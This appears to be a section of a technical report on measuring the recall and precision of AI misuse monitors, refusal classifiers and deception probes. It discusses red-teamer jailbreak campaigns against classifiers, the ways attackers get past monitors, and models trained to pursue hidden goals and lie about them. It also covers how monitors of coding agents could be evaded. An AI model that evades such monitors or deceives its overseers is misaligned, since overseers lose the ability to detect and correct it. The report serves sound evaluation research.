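A tester who has two ways of finding misuse might try to estimate how much both have missed by using capture–recapture, which estimates a hidden total from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

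Here the monitor finds 600 cases of misuse, the pattern finds 400, and 380 cases appear in both lists:

estimated total = 600 × 400 / 380 ≈ 632

The real total is 1,000. The two finders together found 620 cases, so 380 remain undiscovered, but the estimate implies that only 12 do.

The formula assumes that the monitor catches the same share of misuse whether or not the pattern matches it. If the monitor caught 60% of both groups, the overlap would be 240 cases and the estimate would be 600 × 400 / 240 = 1,000, which is correct. In the example, it catches 95% of the misuse that the pattern matches and 37% of the rest, so the estimate is only 632. That total implies a recall of 600/632, or 95%, the same as the figure from the seeded label set. With two finders, these figures always match, because dividing the monitor's finds by the estimated total gives the overlap divided by the pattern's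 finds. This is also the recall on the seeded set, so capture–recapture adds no new evidence about recall.

The method works if being found by one finder does not make a case any more or less likely to be found by the other. A tester can guarantee this by choosing the second set of conversations at random, which amounts to a random audit. Without a random sample, the tester can try to sort the misuse into groups within which the two finders are independent. Imagine that half of the 1,000 cases are blatant and half are subtle:

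| Group | Monitor finds | Pattern finds | Both find | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant (500) | 500 | 375 | 375 | 500 |
| Subtle (500) | 100 | 25 | 5 | 500 |
| Pooled (1,000) | 600 | 400 | 380 | 632 |

The separate estimates add up to the correct total, but the estimate for the subtle group depends on an overlap of only five cases. An overlap of four would change that estimate to 625, and an overlap of six would change it to 417. The tester also has to know which differences between cases matter, and cannot confirm from the two lists alone that the finders are independent within each group.

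The estimate can also be too high. If the monitor blocks most of what it flags, users will mainly report misuse that it let through. With 100 user reports, of which the monitor had flagged only 10, the formula gives 600 × 100 / 10 = 6,000 cases. The formula also requires the monitor and the user reports to cover the same traffic over the same period, and the labels to be correct.

### Evidence from hate speech detection

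Researchers have studied keyword seeding most closely in hate speech, where the behaviour is rare and many datasets began with a word list. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) trained and tested the same kind of classifier on six datasets. Three began as random samples, to which their builders added more abuse, for example by including posts from blocked users. The builders of the other three chose topics or search words likely to turn up abuse. The average of the classifier's F1 scores on abusive and harmless posts was between 83 and 88 on the first three datasets, and about 70 and 72 on two of the others.

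The exception was a popular set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected with 17 search words. The classifier scored 80.5 on it, although only 44% of its abusive tweets contained an openly abusive word, which should have made the abuse hard to detect. The search had brought in many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so words such as "football" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. When Wiegand and colleagues removed the 17 search words from the data, the score fell to 76.3. Removing 25 topic words that had nothing to do with abuse lowered it to 74.7.

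They then ran the classifier on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but manual inspection found that at most 5% were. Its precision on these tweets was therefore no higher than about 7%. On the other five datasets, it scored between 53 and 62. The search words do not explain all of this, because a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and the classifier could have learned that account's style instead.

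The six datasets also came from different sites, so some of the differences between them could be due to the source of the text. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the effect of the sampling method from that of the source by drawing both kinds of sample from the same source. They drew samples of 20,000 posts from each of two sources, Wikipedia discussion pages and the commenting platform Civil Comments. Some samples were drawn at random, and others were drawn from posts containing topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". They trained and tested a classifier within each sample and averaged the results over three samples of each kind.

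| Source | Sample | Abusive posts | Precision | Recall | F1 on abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 85% | 53% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 6.2% | 77% | 39% | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 66% | 23% | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 69% | 18% | 28.9 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" only | 13.6% | 70% | 27% | 38.9 |

The broad list of topic words lowered recall on both sites, the opposite of what happens in the running example. Results differed more between sites than between samples, and Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling method.

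Whether a test set built from seed words overstates or understates accuracy probably depends on how strongly those words indicate the behaviour. The name of a hacking tool is itself a sign of misuse, so a test set seeded with such names is full of easy cases. People discuss immigration both politely and abusively, so the word "immigration" gives the classifier little help. Razo and Kübler did not test classifiers trained on topic samples against random posts, so their results don't show how badly such a classifier would do on ordinary traffic. The football experiment came closer to testing this, but it covered only tweets that mentioned football or sport, where the classifier was especially likely to go wrong.

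Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, measured how many hateful tweets a word list misses. They scored a large random sample of tweets with a range of models trained on five earlier datasets, then labelled 4,999 tweets drawn at random from those that at least one model had scored above a threshold. About 13% of the tweets labelled hateful contained no word from a long list of hate words (14.6 without a listed word for every 100 with one).

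In their test set, a classifier based on the language model BERT caught 54.6% of the 119 hateful tweets with a listed word, but only 4 of the 15 without one, or 26.7%. Two other classifiers also caught a smaller share of the tweets without a listed word. Because there were only 15 such tweets, BERT's recall on them could be anywhere from 11% to 52%. Its overall recall was 51%, so a test set containing only tweets with listed words would have overstated it by only about three points.

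The overstatement is this small because the list is very broad. It also matched 64% of the harmless tweets in the test set, whereas the pattern in the running example matches fewer than 1% of harmless conversations. The 13% is probably an underestimate, because the models that picked the tweets were trained mostly on datasets seeded with keywords, a limitation that Rahman and colleagues acknowledge.

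For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled 240,000 tweets at random, rather than by keyword, from a single day in September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. Three people labelled each tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful. The researchers then tested publicly available models on these tweets, on existing academic datasets, and on HateCheck, a collection of short test cases that probe known weaknesses. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

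Seeding accounts for only part of this drop, because average precision falls with the base rate. But Tonneau and colleagues also found differences within the classes. Among the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. The hateful tweets also targeted different groups from those the academic datasets emphasise. The size of the drop varied greatly by language. Perspective API's average precision fell from 58.9% to 10.1% in English but only from 40.1% to 37.7% in French, so readers cannot correct results from academic datasets by one standard amount.

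### Phrase matching for refusals

Chatbots often decline requests with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", so phrase matching is an obvious way to find refusals. Researchers may have people label the responses that contain such a phrase. Those labels are sound, but refusals in other words are missing, just as unmatched misuse is missing in the running example. Researchers may instead treat the match itself as the label. A monitor that correctly flags an unusually worded refusal then gets a false positive, and one that flags every apology looks better than it is.

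Errors in the labels can be large. *XSTest* (2023), a test of whether chatbots refuse safe requests that merely sound dangerous, compared hand labels with those from a phrase matcher, which counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The models tested are now old, but the matcher both missed refusals and counted other responses as refusals.

| Model and prompts | Refusals by hand (full or partial) | Refusals by phrase matching |
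|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unsafe prompts | 36% | 7.5% |
| Mistral with a safety prompt, unsafe prompts | 96.5% | 67% |
| Llama 2 with its system prompt, safe prompts | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4, safe prompts | 8.4% | 13.2% |

GPT-4 answered a question about disposing of a dead hamster, but the matcher counted the answer as a refusal because it opened with condolences. Even so, both methods ranked the models in broadly the same order.

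Later studies report different results on how well phrase matching works. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of unsafe requests, reports a Cohen's kappa of only 0.37 between keyword matching and human labels, against about 0.81 for small language models trained for the task. Its definition of refusal makes matching difficult, because a response counts as a refusal unless it contains content that directly helps with the request, whatever phrases it uses. In addition, half of the labelled responses were to altered requests, such as translated or encoded ones, and some models replied to these with nonsense or by repeating the request.

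*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that phrase matching agreed with human annotators on 90.0% of responses to the XSTest prompts (kappa 0.80), while WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed with them on 96.3%. But these figures cover only the 401 of 450 responses on which all three annotators agreed with each other. On all 450, phrase matching agreed with the individual annotators 84% to 88% of the time, so leaving out the disputed responses made it look more accurate.

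Phrase matching works best on models that refuse in a uniform way. *RULE* (2025), which trains models to decline questions about material they are supposed to forget, reports over 95% agreement between phrase matching and people on samples from its training runs. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends string matching for XSTest, citing an earlier comparison with human labels, but reports an exception for a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. String matching found refusals in 0.4% of the base model's responses, while a classifier found them in 3.2%, probably because base models do not reliably use the stock phrases. A team that uses a phrase list on a new model therefore needs to check it again.

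That check can itself depend on how the team chose the responses. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used regular expressions to count refusals in 2,390 conversations from a student cyber-defence competition. Their patterns included general warnings such as "could be used for", which can also occur in a helpful answer. In a validation set of 200 responses, the patterns marked 50% as refusals, people marked 35%, and the two sets of labels matched on 80%. These figures imply 65 correct matches, 35 false ones and 5 missed refusals, so the patterns had a precision of 65% and a recall of 93%.

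Campbell and colleagues describe the 200 responses as a random sample, but the patterns matched only 12.2% of the full dataset. A random sample would have contained about 24 matches instead of 100, so matches were almost certainly oversampled. If the sample consisted of 100 random matches and 100 random non-matches, the full dataset's 291 matches would contain about 189 true refusals, and its 2,099 non-matches about 105 more. The patterns' recall would then be 64% instead of 93%. Campbell and colleagues infer from the validation that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but under the same assumption the true overall rate would be about 12.3%, almost the same as the 12.2% they report. This estimate is rough because it depends on the five missed refusals among 100 non-matches.

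A pattern can also make more mistakes on one of the groups a study compares than on another. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested whether chatbots treated people differently by nationality. In one of their two experiments, the model Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. Their original pattern missed 20 of these refusals because they contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 concerned North Koreans, so the pattern's recall was 66% for North Koreans and 100% for Americans, and it would have given a ratio of 1.15.

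Human review corrects such errors only in the responses that people read. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) combines phrase matching with a language model as judge. Annotators reviewed 500 random responses that the judge had called refusals and decided that 136 were not. Precision was therefore about 73%, but recall is unknown because a review of flagged responses alone cannot measure it. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses string matching followed by human review, which can improve recall only if reviewers also read responses that matched no string.

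*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a better use of keywords, which is to help find likely errors for a person to label. To check the paper's two language-model judges, the researchers selected 100 responses, deliberately favouring difficult kinds, including those without refusal keywords. A person read and labelled all of them without seeing the judges' verdicts. Where the two judges agreed with each other, they matched the person on 81 of 89 responses (91%). This figure is probably lower than it would be on ordinary responses because the sample favoured hard ones, although it excludes the 11 responses on which the judges disagreed.

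### User and staff reports

Reports from users or employees are also seeds, and they limit the label set to what people notice and object to. A user may well complain about an unhelpful refusal, but someone who asked for help with a cyberattack and got it has no reason to, and a user whom a model has deceived does not know there is anything to report. Reports may therefore leave out most of the important cases of misuse and deception.

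For this reason, high recall on reported cases is weak evidence of high recall on all misuse, even when there are many reports. Suppose users report 50 cases of misuse, and the monitor has flagged all of them. If the 50 were a random sample of all misuse, the tester could be 95% confident that recall was above 94%. But if they are all blatant cases from band A, the monitor would have caught every one even with a true recall of 60%.

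OpenAI made such a comparison in March 2026 and reported that its monitor for internal coding agents had flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as cases they had not. The monitor read 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but that figure does not measure how much of the misbehaviour in that traffic it caught.

One reader objected that employee reports are a weak standard for judging the monitor. The reader argued that without tests against behaviour designed to evade the monitor, nobody can tell whether the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI lists as rare or never seen are really so uncommon. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor replied that a model would first have to come up with a way to evade it. The researcher expected the monitor to catch this planning, because the models' written reasoning currently seems easy to monitor and hard for them to control.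 The researcher added that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was a high priority.

The reply gives a reason to expect good recall against deliberate evasion, but it does not measure recall. A model can also misbehave without planning to hide it, for instance by quietly working around a restriction in a way that looks normal to both the employee and the monitor. The extra cases the monitor found show that employees missed some misbehaviour, but not how much both missed. Capture–recapture would not help here, because when one finder catches everything the other reports, the formula always gives a total equal to the first finder's own count, which implies that it missed nothing.

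User reports are more informative when they conflict with the monitor's output. A single confirmed report of misbehaviour that the monitor didn't flag proves that the monitor misses some cases, and gives the team an example to investigate.

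## Labels from red-teaming, staged deception and curated test sets

When a behaviour is rare in the traffic, testers often produce the examples themselves. In red-teaming, people or programs try to get harmful help from a model despite its safeguards, and each attempt provides an example of misuse. Researchers who study deception set up situations designed to elicit lies from a model. Other teams assemble test sets from synthetic conversations, past failures and requests chosen by experts. These examples can show whether a monitor catches dangerous cases that would probably be missing from a sample of traffic, but not what share of the misuse in the traffic the monitor catches.

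### Why staged examples have no weight

A conversation written by a red-teamer was never in the traffic, so it has no selection probability from which to calculate a weight. Real conversations had no chance of entering the red-team set, so the coverage gap is the entire target traffic.

Suppose red-teamers write 100 plain requests for harmful help and 400 disguised ones, and the example monitor flags 90 of the plain requests and 160 of the disguised ones. Its recall on this set is 250/500, or 50%, but a different mix of the same two kinds could give anything from 40% to 90%. A tester might reweight the results to match the mix in real misuse. If 40% of real misuse is plain requests, the adjusted recall is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%, which matches the monitor's true recall. But the tester has to label real traffic to learn the 40% figure. The adjustment also assumes that the monitor catches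 real plain requests as often as staged ones, which the red-team set can't confirm.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) roughly converts a result on difficult prompts into an estimate for normal use, although it tests the model and not a monitor. The test checks for harmful stereotypes by comparing answers to users with typically male and typically female names. OpenAI chose about 600 prompts to be ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and divides the measured bias by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. Using the same factor for every model assumes that each is a tenth as biased on ordinary prompts as on these. That assumption would fail for a new model that improved mainly on the difficult prompts.

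### Test sets made of an earlier monitor's misses

Teams like to keep the examples their current monitor misses, because they no longer learn much from easy ones. Suppose the current monitor catches 600 of 1,000 misuse conversations, and a team uses the 400 it misses to compare it with a rival. The rival also catches 600 of the 1,000, including 160 of those 400. On the 400 kept conversations, the current monitor scores 0% and the rival scores 40%, even though each catches 60% of the full set.

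| Misuse cases | Rival flags | Rival misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running monitor flags | 440 | 160 | 600 |
| Running monitor misses | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| All misuse | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Both monitors have a recall of 60% on all misuse, but on the retained set the running monitor scores 0% and the rival 40%. If the team had kept the rival's misses, the running monitor would score 40% and the rival 0%. Testing a new monitor on the old one's flags causes the opposite error, because the old monitor always scores 100%.

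A monitor scores well on a retained set mainly by making different mistakes from the monitor that shaped the set. For example, a weaker monitor that catches half of all misuse, regardless of whether the running monitor catches it, would score 50% on the retained set. It would appear to beat the rival, although its true recall is ten points lower. A retrained copy of the running monitor that repeated most of its mistakes would score close to zero.

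The retained set is still useful if the team also tests the rival on a random sample of the running monitor's hits. The rival catches 440 of those 600, or 73%, so its overall recall is 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 40% = 60%. The team has to estimate the 0.6, which is the running monitor's own recall, from other data.

Researchers build many benchmarks by selecting examples that models find hard. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes test sets from which researchers removed examples that one model found easy, sets that keep only human-written examples that fooled a model, and recent benchmarks that drop any question that enough models in a panel answer correctly.

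Phang and colleagues measured the effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered test sets for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, using a single model as the adversary each time. The filtered sets were harder for every model, and the models' ranking depended on the adversary. Models built on the same pretrained base as the adversary did worst. None of them rose in the ranking, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. Phang and colleagues suggest that some of the reordering is noise, because filtering pushes scores towards chance.

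These were language-understanding tasks and older models, but monitors can share mistakes for the same reason. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 follow-up to the paper on Claude's filters, compared the scores that a probe and two separate language models, which Anthropic had fine-tuned as classifiers, gave to red-team conversations. The larger classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. A test set made of the larger classifier's misses would therefore probably favour the probe over the smaller classifier, whichever was better overall.

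### Recall under attack

Testing on attacks is still useful because an attacker will look for whatever the monitor misses. Most people behind the misuse in last month's traffic made no great effort to evade the monitor, so even a perfect measurement of recall on that traffic would be a poor guide to recall against someone who tries hard to evade it.

An attacker's chance of getting past a monitor also depends on how many times they try. If a monitor had a recall of 95% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the chance could be higher, unless the operator bans them after the first few flags.

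Alfano and colleagues' cyber-misuse probe looks more effective when results are counted by attempt than by task. They replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan, against the language model that the probe protects. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts succeeded. With it, 0.56% succeeded and went unflagged, so the probe caught about 93% of the successful attacks. But Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful tasks, and on 16 of those 77 at least one success still went unflagged. An attacker who needs only one working method would still have had one for about a fifth of the tasks. Shade received no feedback from the probe, so the replay measures recall only on recorded attacks. An attacker who could adapt to the probe would probably do better.

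*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports results under attack and on ordinary traffic. Its final system blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in two stages. A probe that needs little compute scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned language model, whose score is combined with the probe's. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that works on many questions. The paper counts a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight target questions, it gets an answer with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

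| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads requests and replies together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

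The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but the evidence that it is safer than the previous generation is weaker than the rates suggest. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none. The vulnerability rate also differs from a miss rate, because it counts methods that work across most of the target questions and divides by every query red-teamers submitted, including any number of near-identical ones.

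The result also depends on who the attackers are. No participant in the paid red-teaming programme found a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system without a probe. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Reports of recall under attack therefore need to include the attackers' skill, time, tools and knowledge of the monitor, just as reports of ordinary recall need to include a definition of the target traffic.

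### What a flag rate shows

The refusal rates in the table come from real traffic. Anthropic ran the final system in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real conversations without affecting them, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Such a flag rate requires no labels, so it is easy to compute and free of selection effects.

In the symbols used earlier, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

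flag rate = r·b + f·(1−b)

A monitor's false flags cannot exceed its total flags. If it flags 0.05% of queries, at most 500 queries in a million are falsely flagged, and when misuse is rare the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. But precision could be anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on how many of those flags are correct. Recall is just as uncertain, because the flag rate doesn't measure how much misuse the monitor missed.

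An estimate of the base rate slightly narrows the range of possible precision and recall. If a monitor flags 500 of a million queries and 1,000 of the million are misuse, recall is at most 50%. If only 100 are misuse, recall could be 100%, but at least 400 of the flags are false, so precision is at most 20%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the paper for general readers, gives the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The summary's version is a cautious estimate of the false positive rate, since the true rate can hardly be higher. Using it to calculate precision would be misleading, because it counts every refused query as harmless.

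The summary also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original system's 0.38%. The previous-generation system in the table, which Anthropic tested with newly set thresholds, refused only 0.073% of production queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

### Challenging and representative benchmarks

The GPT-5.4 card reports results on two kinds of test set drawn from production. For one kind, the challenging benchmarks, OpenAI selected conversations that its existing models did not handle well, so these benchmarks resemble the retained set above. The card warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

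For the representative benchmarks, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each. An automated labeller then checked the replies. OpenAI estimated from the results that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 outputs. The estimate may still be off because traffic changes over time, the full context of a real conversation is hard to reconstruct, and even a few labelling mistakes matter at such a low violation rate.

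Both kinds of benchmark measure how often the model produces something it shouldn't, so neither gives a monitor's precision or recall. The representative figure is still useful for testing a monitor of the model's outputs, because it estimates the base rate. At a base rate of one violation in 2,100, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 4%.

The card's cybersecurity tests mix the two approaches. OpenAI took some prompts from production, choosing them partly by classifier flags and partly by grouping similar prompts, to emphasise difficult or ambiguous cases. It also wrote synthetic prompts for situations that are rare in real use. Which model looks safer depends on the set used. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with policy more often than GPT-5.2 Thinking on the production prompts (97.8% against 96.6%) but slightly less often on the synthetic ones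 (98.7% against 99.3%).

### Whether staged deception is deception

It is often unclear whether a staged example of deception contains any deception, whereas a red-teamer's request for help with a weapon is clearly harmful. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. To label it, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and a transcript may not show either.

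It is hard to tell strategic deception from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any theory of what they think, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons or just picked up a habit of wording. Researchers can find out only by changing the situation and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

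Role-play is another difficulty. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, gives models a role and a reason to lie. In one case, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, which MASK labels as dishonest, but it wrote the denial as a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and the larger and newer ones mostly found them unconvincing. The question itself may have made the models suspicious. But when asked more neutrally who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher or engineer, which it seldom did for real prompts.

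Instructions can cause a similar confusion. In an early version of another test, a user asked a multiple-choice biology question and said that a correct answer would help to build a weapon. The model Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer and then wrote openly that the error was deliberate, which makes these answers doubtful examples of deception.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it, whereas models playing MASK's characters almost always stopped role-playing when asked. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so it was probably not just obeying instructions when told it was Qwen. A researcher could label its claims to be Qwen as lies, but they were honest mistakes if the prompt changed its belief.

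If some of these labels are wrong, the measured recall will be wrong too. Suppose a test set has 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, but 40 of them are really role-play. A detector that catches all 60 real cases and correctly ignores the role-play would score 60% recall, while one that flags every false statement would score 100%.

Smith and colleagues assess five ways around the problem and consider all of them useful but none sufficient:

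- Researchers can look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intention. Such statements are easier to produce, but the researcher still has to establish what the model believes, and role-play is still ambiguous.
- They can take labels from the model's written reasoning. A stated plan to deceive leaves little doubt, but this method labels all unstated deception as honest. A test built on it can't tell a detector of deception from a detector of people or models talking about deception.
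- They can train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. They then have to check that the training worked, which is hardest when the model also learns to hide the belief.
- They can study deception that arises in realistic tasks, where a model's actions give better evidence of its beliefs. Such cases have many competing explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.
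- They can hope that a detector that works on simple cases also works on complex ones. This may be true, but without confidently labelled complex cases nobody can check.

*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, follows the first of these suggestions. It counts a statement as a knowing falsehood if the conversation contains clear evidence against it, if the model's answer reverses once the researchers remove the pressure to lie, or if training must have taught the model the opposite. The researchers trained probes mostly on the simplest kind of falsehood, which contradicts something earlier in the conversation, and then tested the probes on harder cases.

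One test applied probes to eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. AUC is the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 50%. The probes' AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, just over 80% for two, and 63% for the last. This is good evidence that such probes can detect lies that a reader of the transcript could not.

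The exceptions show that the labelling problem remains. One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied doing so, but behaved normally with users of a free tier. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users. If the denials to free users were lies, the probe missed nearly all of them. If the model does not hold the goal while talking to free users, as the researchers suggest, those denials were honest and the probe was right not to flag them. The researchers similarly argue that the model with the 63% AUC may not believe it has the hidden goal, and in that case they have evidence besides the probe's score, including results from a separate tool for interpreting activations. Without such evidence, the argument would be circular, because they would be using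 the probe to correct the labels that test it.

### Transfer between kinds of deception

Even if every label is right, a result on one kind of staged deception may not hold for another. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on simple factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. They tested the probes on ten deception datasets, using the small model Gemma 2 9B.

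| Probe | Mean AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic instruction to be deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe on average | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The generic probe's AUC ranged from 0.984 on a dataset of straightforward instructed lies to 0.374 on one part of MASK, where it usually scored honest answers higher than deceptive ones. When Natarajan and colleagues instead trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on held-out examples from that dataset, AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A developer who saw only the same-dataset results would think deception detection was almost solved.

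The 0.797 is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing how all of them did on it. They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. *Telling FIBS* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about a general detector, and reports AUCs of about 98% on two collections of sabotage tasks that the training data did not cover. Its probes were trained on about 150,000 varied conversations, compared with about 200 facts for Natarajan and colleagues, and were used on much larger models. The *Telling FIBS* probes did far worse on the smallest models, so the two papers may disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

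*Telling FIBS* reports recall at a 1% false positive rate for its sabotage tasks, but it set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test set itself, so the rate is 1% by construction. On new traffic, the same threshold could flag more or less than 1% of harmless steps, and the paper warns that false positives may be a problem in real use.

### Thresholds set on curated harmless examples

Harmless examples in a curated set are often hard negatives, which resemble the behaviour but do not contain it. An example is a security student's question about a famous data breach. A threshold that flags 1% or 5% of hard negatives may flag a very different share of ordinary traffic, and precision depends heavily on that share. If 0.1% of traffic contains the behaviour, a monitor with 90% recall has a precision of about 8% at a 1% false positive rate and about 2% at a 5% rate.

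Alfano and colleagues' 5% thresholds, for example, flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. The sources in their main test set also differ widely. The last column below gives the precision each pair of rates would imply at a base rate of 0.1%.

| Source of test transcripts | Benign transcripts flagged | Harmful transcripts caught | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks and harmless tasks | 2.48% | 97.8% | 3.8% |
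| Deployment data | 6.93% | 92.5% | 1.3% |
| Handshake (data vendor) | 9.64% | 98.1% | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan | 19.30% | 89.8% | 0.5% |

The Gray Swan rate has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, so it is only a rough estimate. About 45% of the deployment transcripts contain harm, so they are almost certainly not a random sample of real traffic, even though that row looks closest to it. The harmless transcripts in that row may also be unusually hard to classify.

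Two monitors calibrated on the same curated examples can still flag ordinary traffic at very different rates. An alternative probe design in the same paper flagged 6.02% of benign test transcripts, close to the main probe's 5.44%. It flagged 1.62% of the coding sessions, almost three times the main probe's rate.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the opposite approach, which sets the threshold on ordinary prompts. The researchers chose each probe's threshold using short attacks and short everyday prompts unrelated to coding. Because real attacks are rare, they gave a percentage point of false positives ten times the weight of a percentage point of missed attacks. When tested on other kinds of harmless input, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.71% of short hard negatives that security experts had selected and labelled, and 11.48% of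 multi-turn ones. The last figure is consistent with 7 false flags in 61 conversations, which would put the true rate anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

Hard negatives matter for precision only in proportion to how common they are. If they made up 1% of the harmless traffic, the selected probe's overall false positive rate would be 0.99 × 0.7% + 0.01 × 6.71%, or about 0.76%. With the probe's 91% recall on short attacks and a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 11%. A tester who used the hard-negative rate alone would calculate a precision of 1.3%. Testers cannot determine the share of hard negatives in the traffic from a curated set.

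The largest changes came with input length. The researchers made long prompts by surrounding short requests with public code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Plain attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
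| One variant that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |

The three probes perform similarly on short prompts. On long ones, the plain attention probe misses most attacks and the last variant flags most harmless requests. Testing only short prompts would have revealed neither failure. Real long conversations may differ from these artificial ones, so even the selected probe's error rates on long prompts are only a guide to its performance in real use.

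Thresholds transfer better when the harmless examples resemble production traffic. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic set the previous-generation system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and it then refused 0.073% of production queries. The classifier that reads requests and replies together, with the same target, refused 0.038%. Even so, when the researchers set their probe and their separate classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

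An operator with access to the traffic can avoid much of this uncertainty by setting the threshold on a random, unlabelled sample of it. If the monitor flags 0.2% of that sample, its false positive rate is at most about 0.2%, however it performs on hard negatives. Precision is then recall times the base rate, divided by the flag rate. With 90% recall and a base rate of 0.1%, it would be 0.0009/0.002, or 45%. The unlabelled sample provides the flag rate, but recall and the base rate still have to come from labelled traffic.

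## Reweighting labels by their chance of selection

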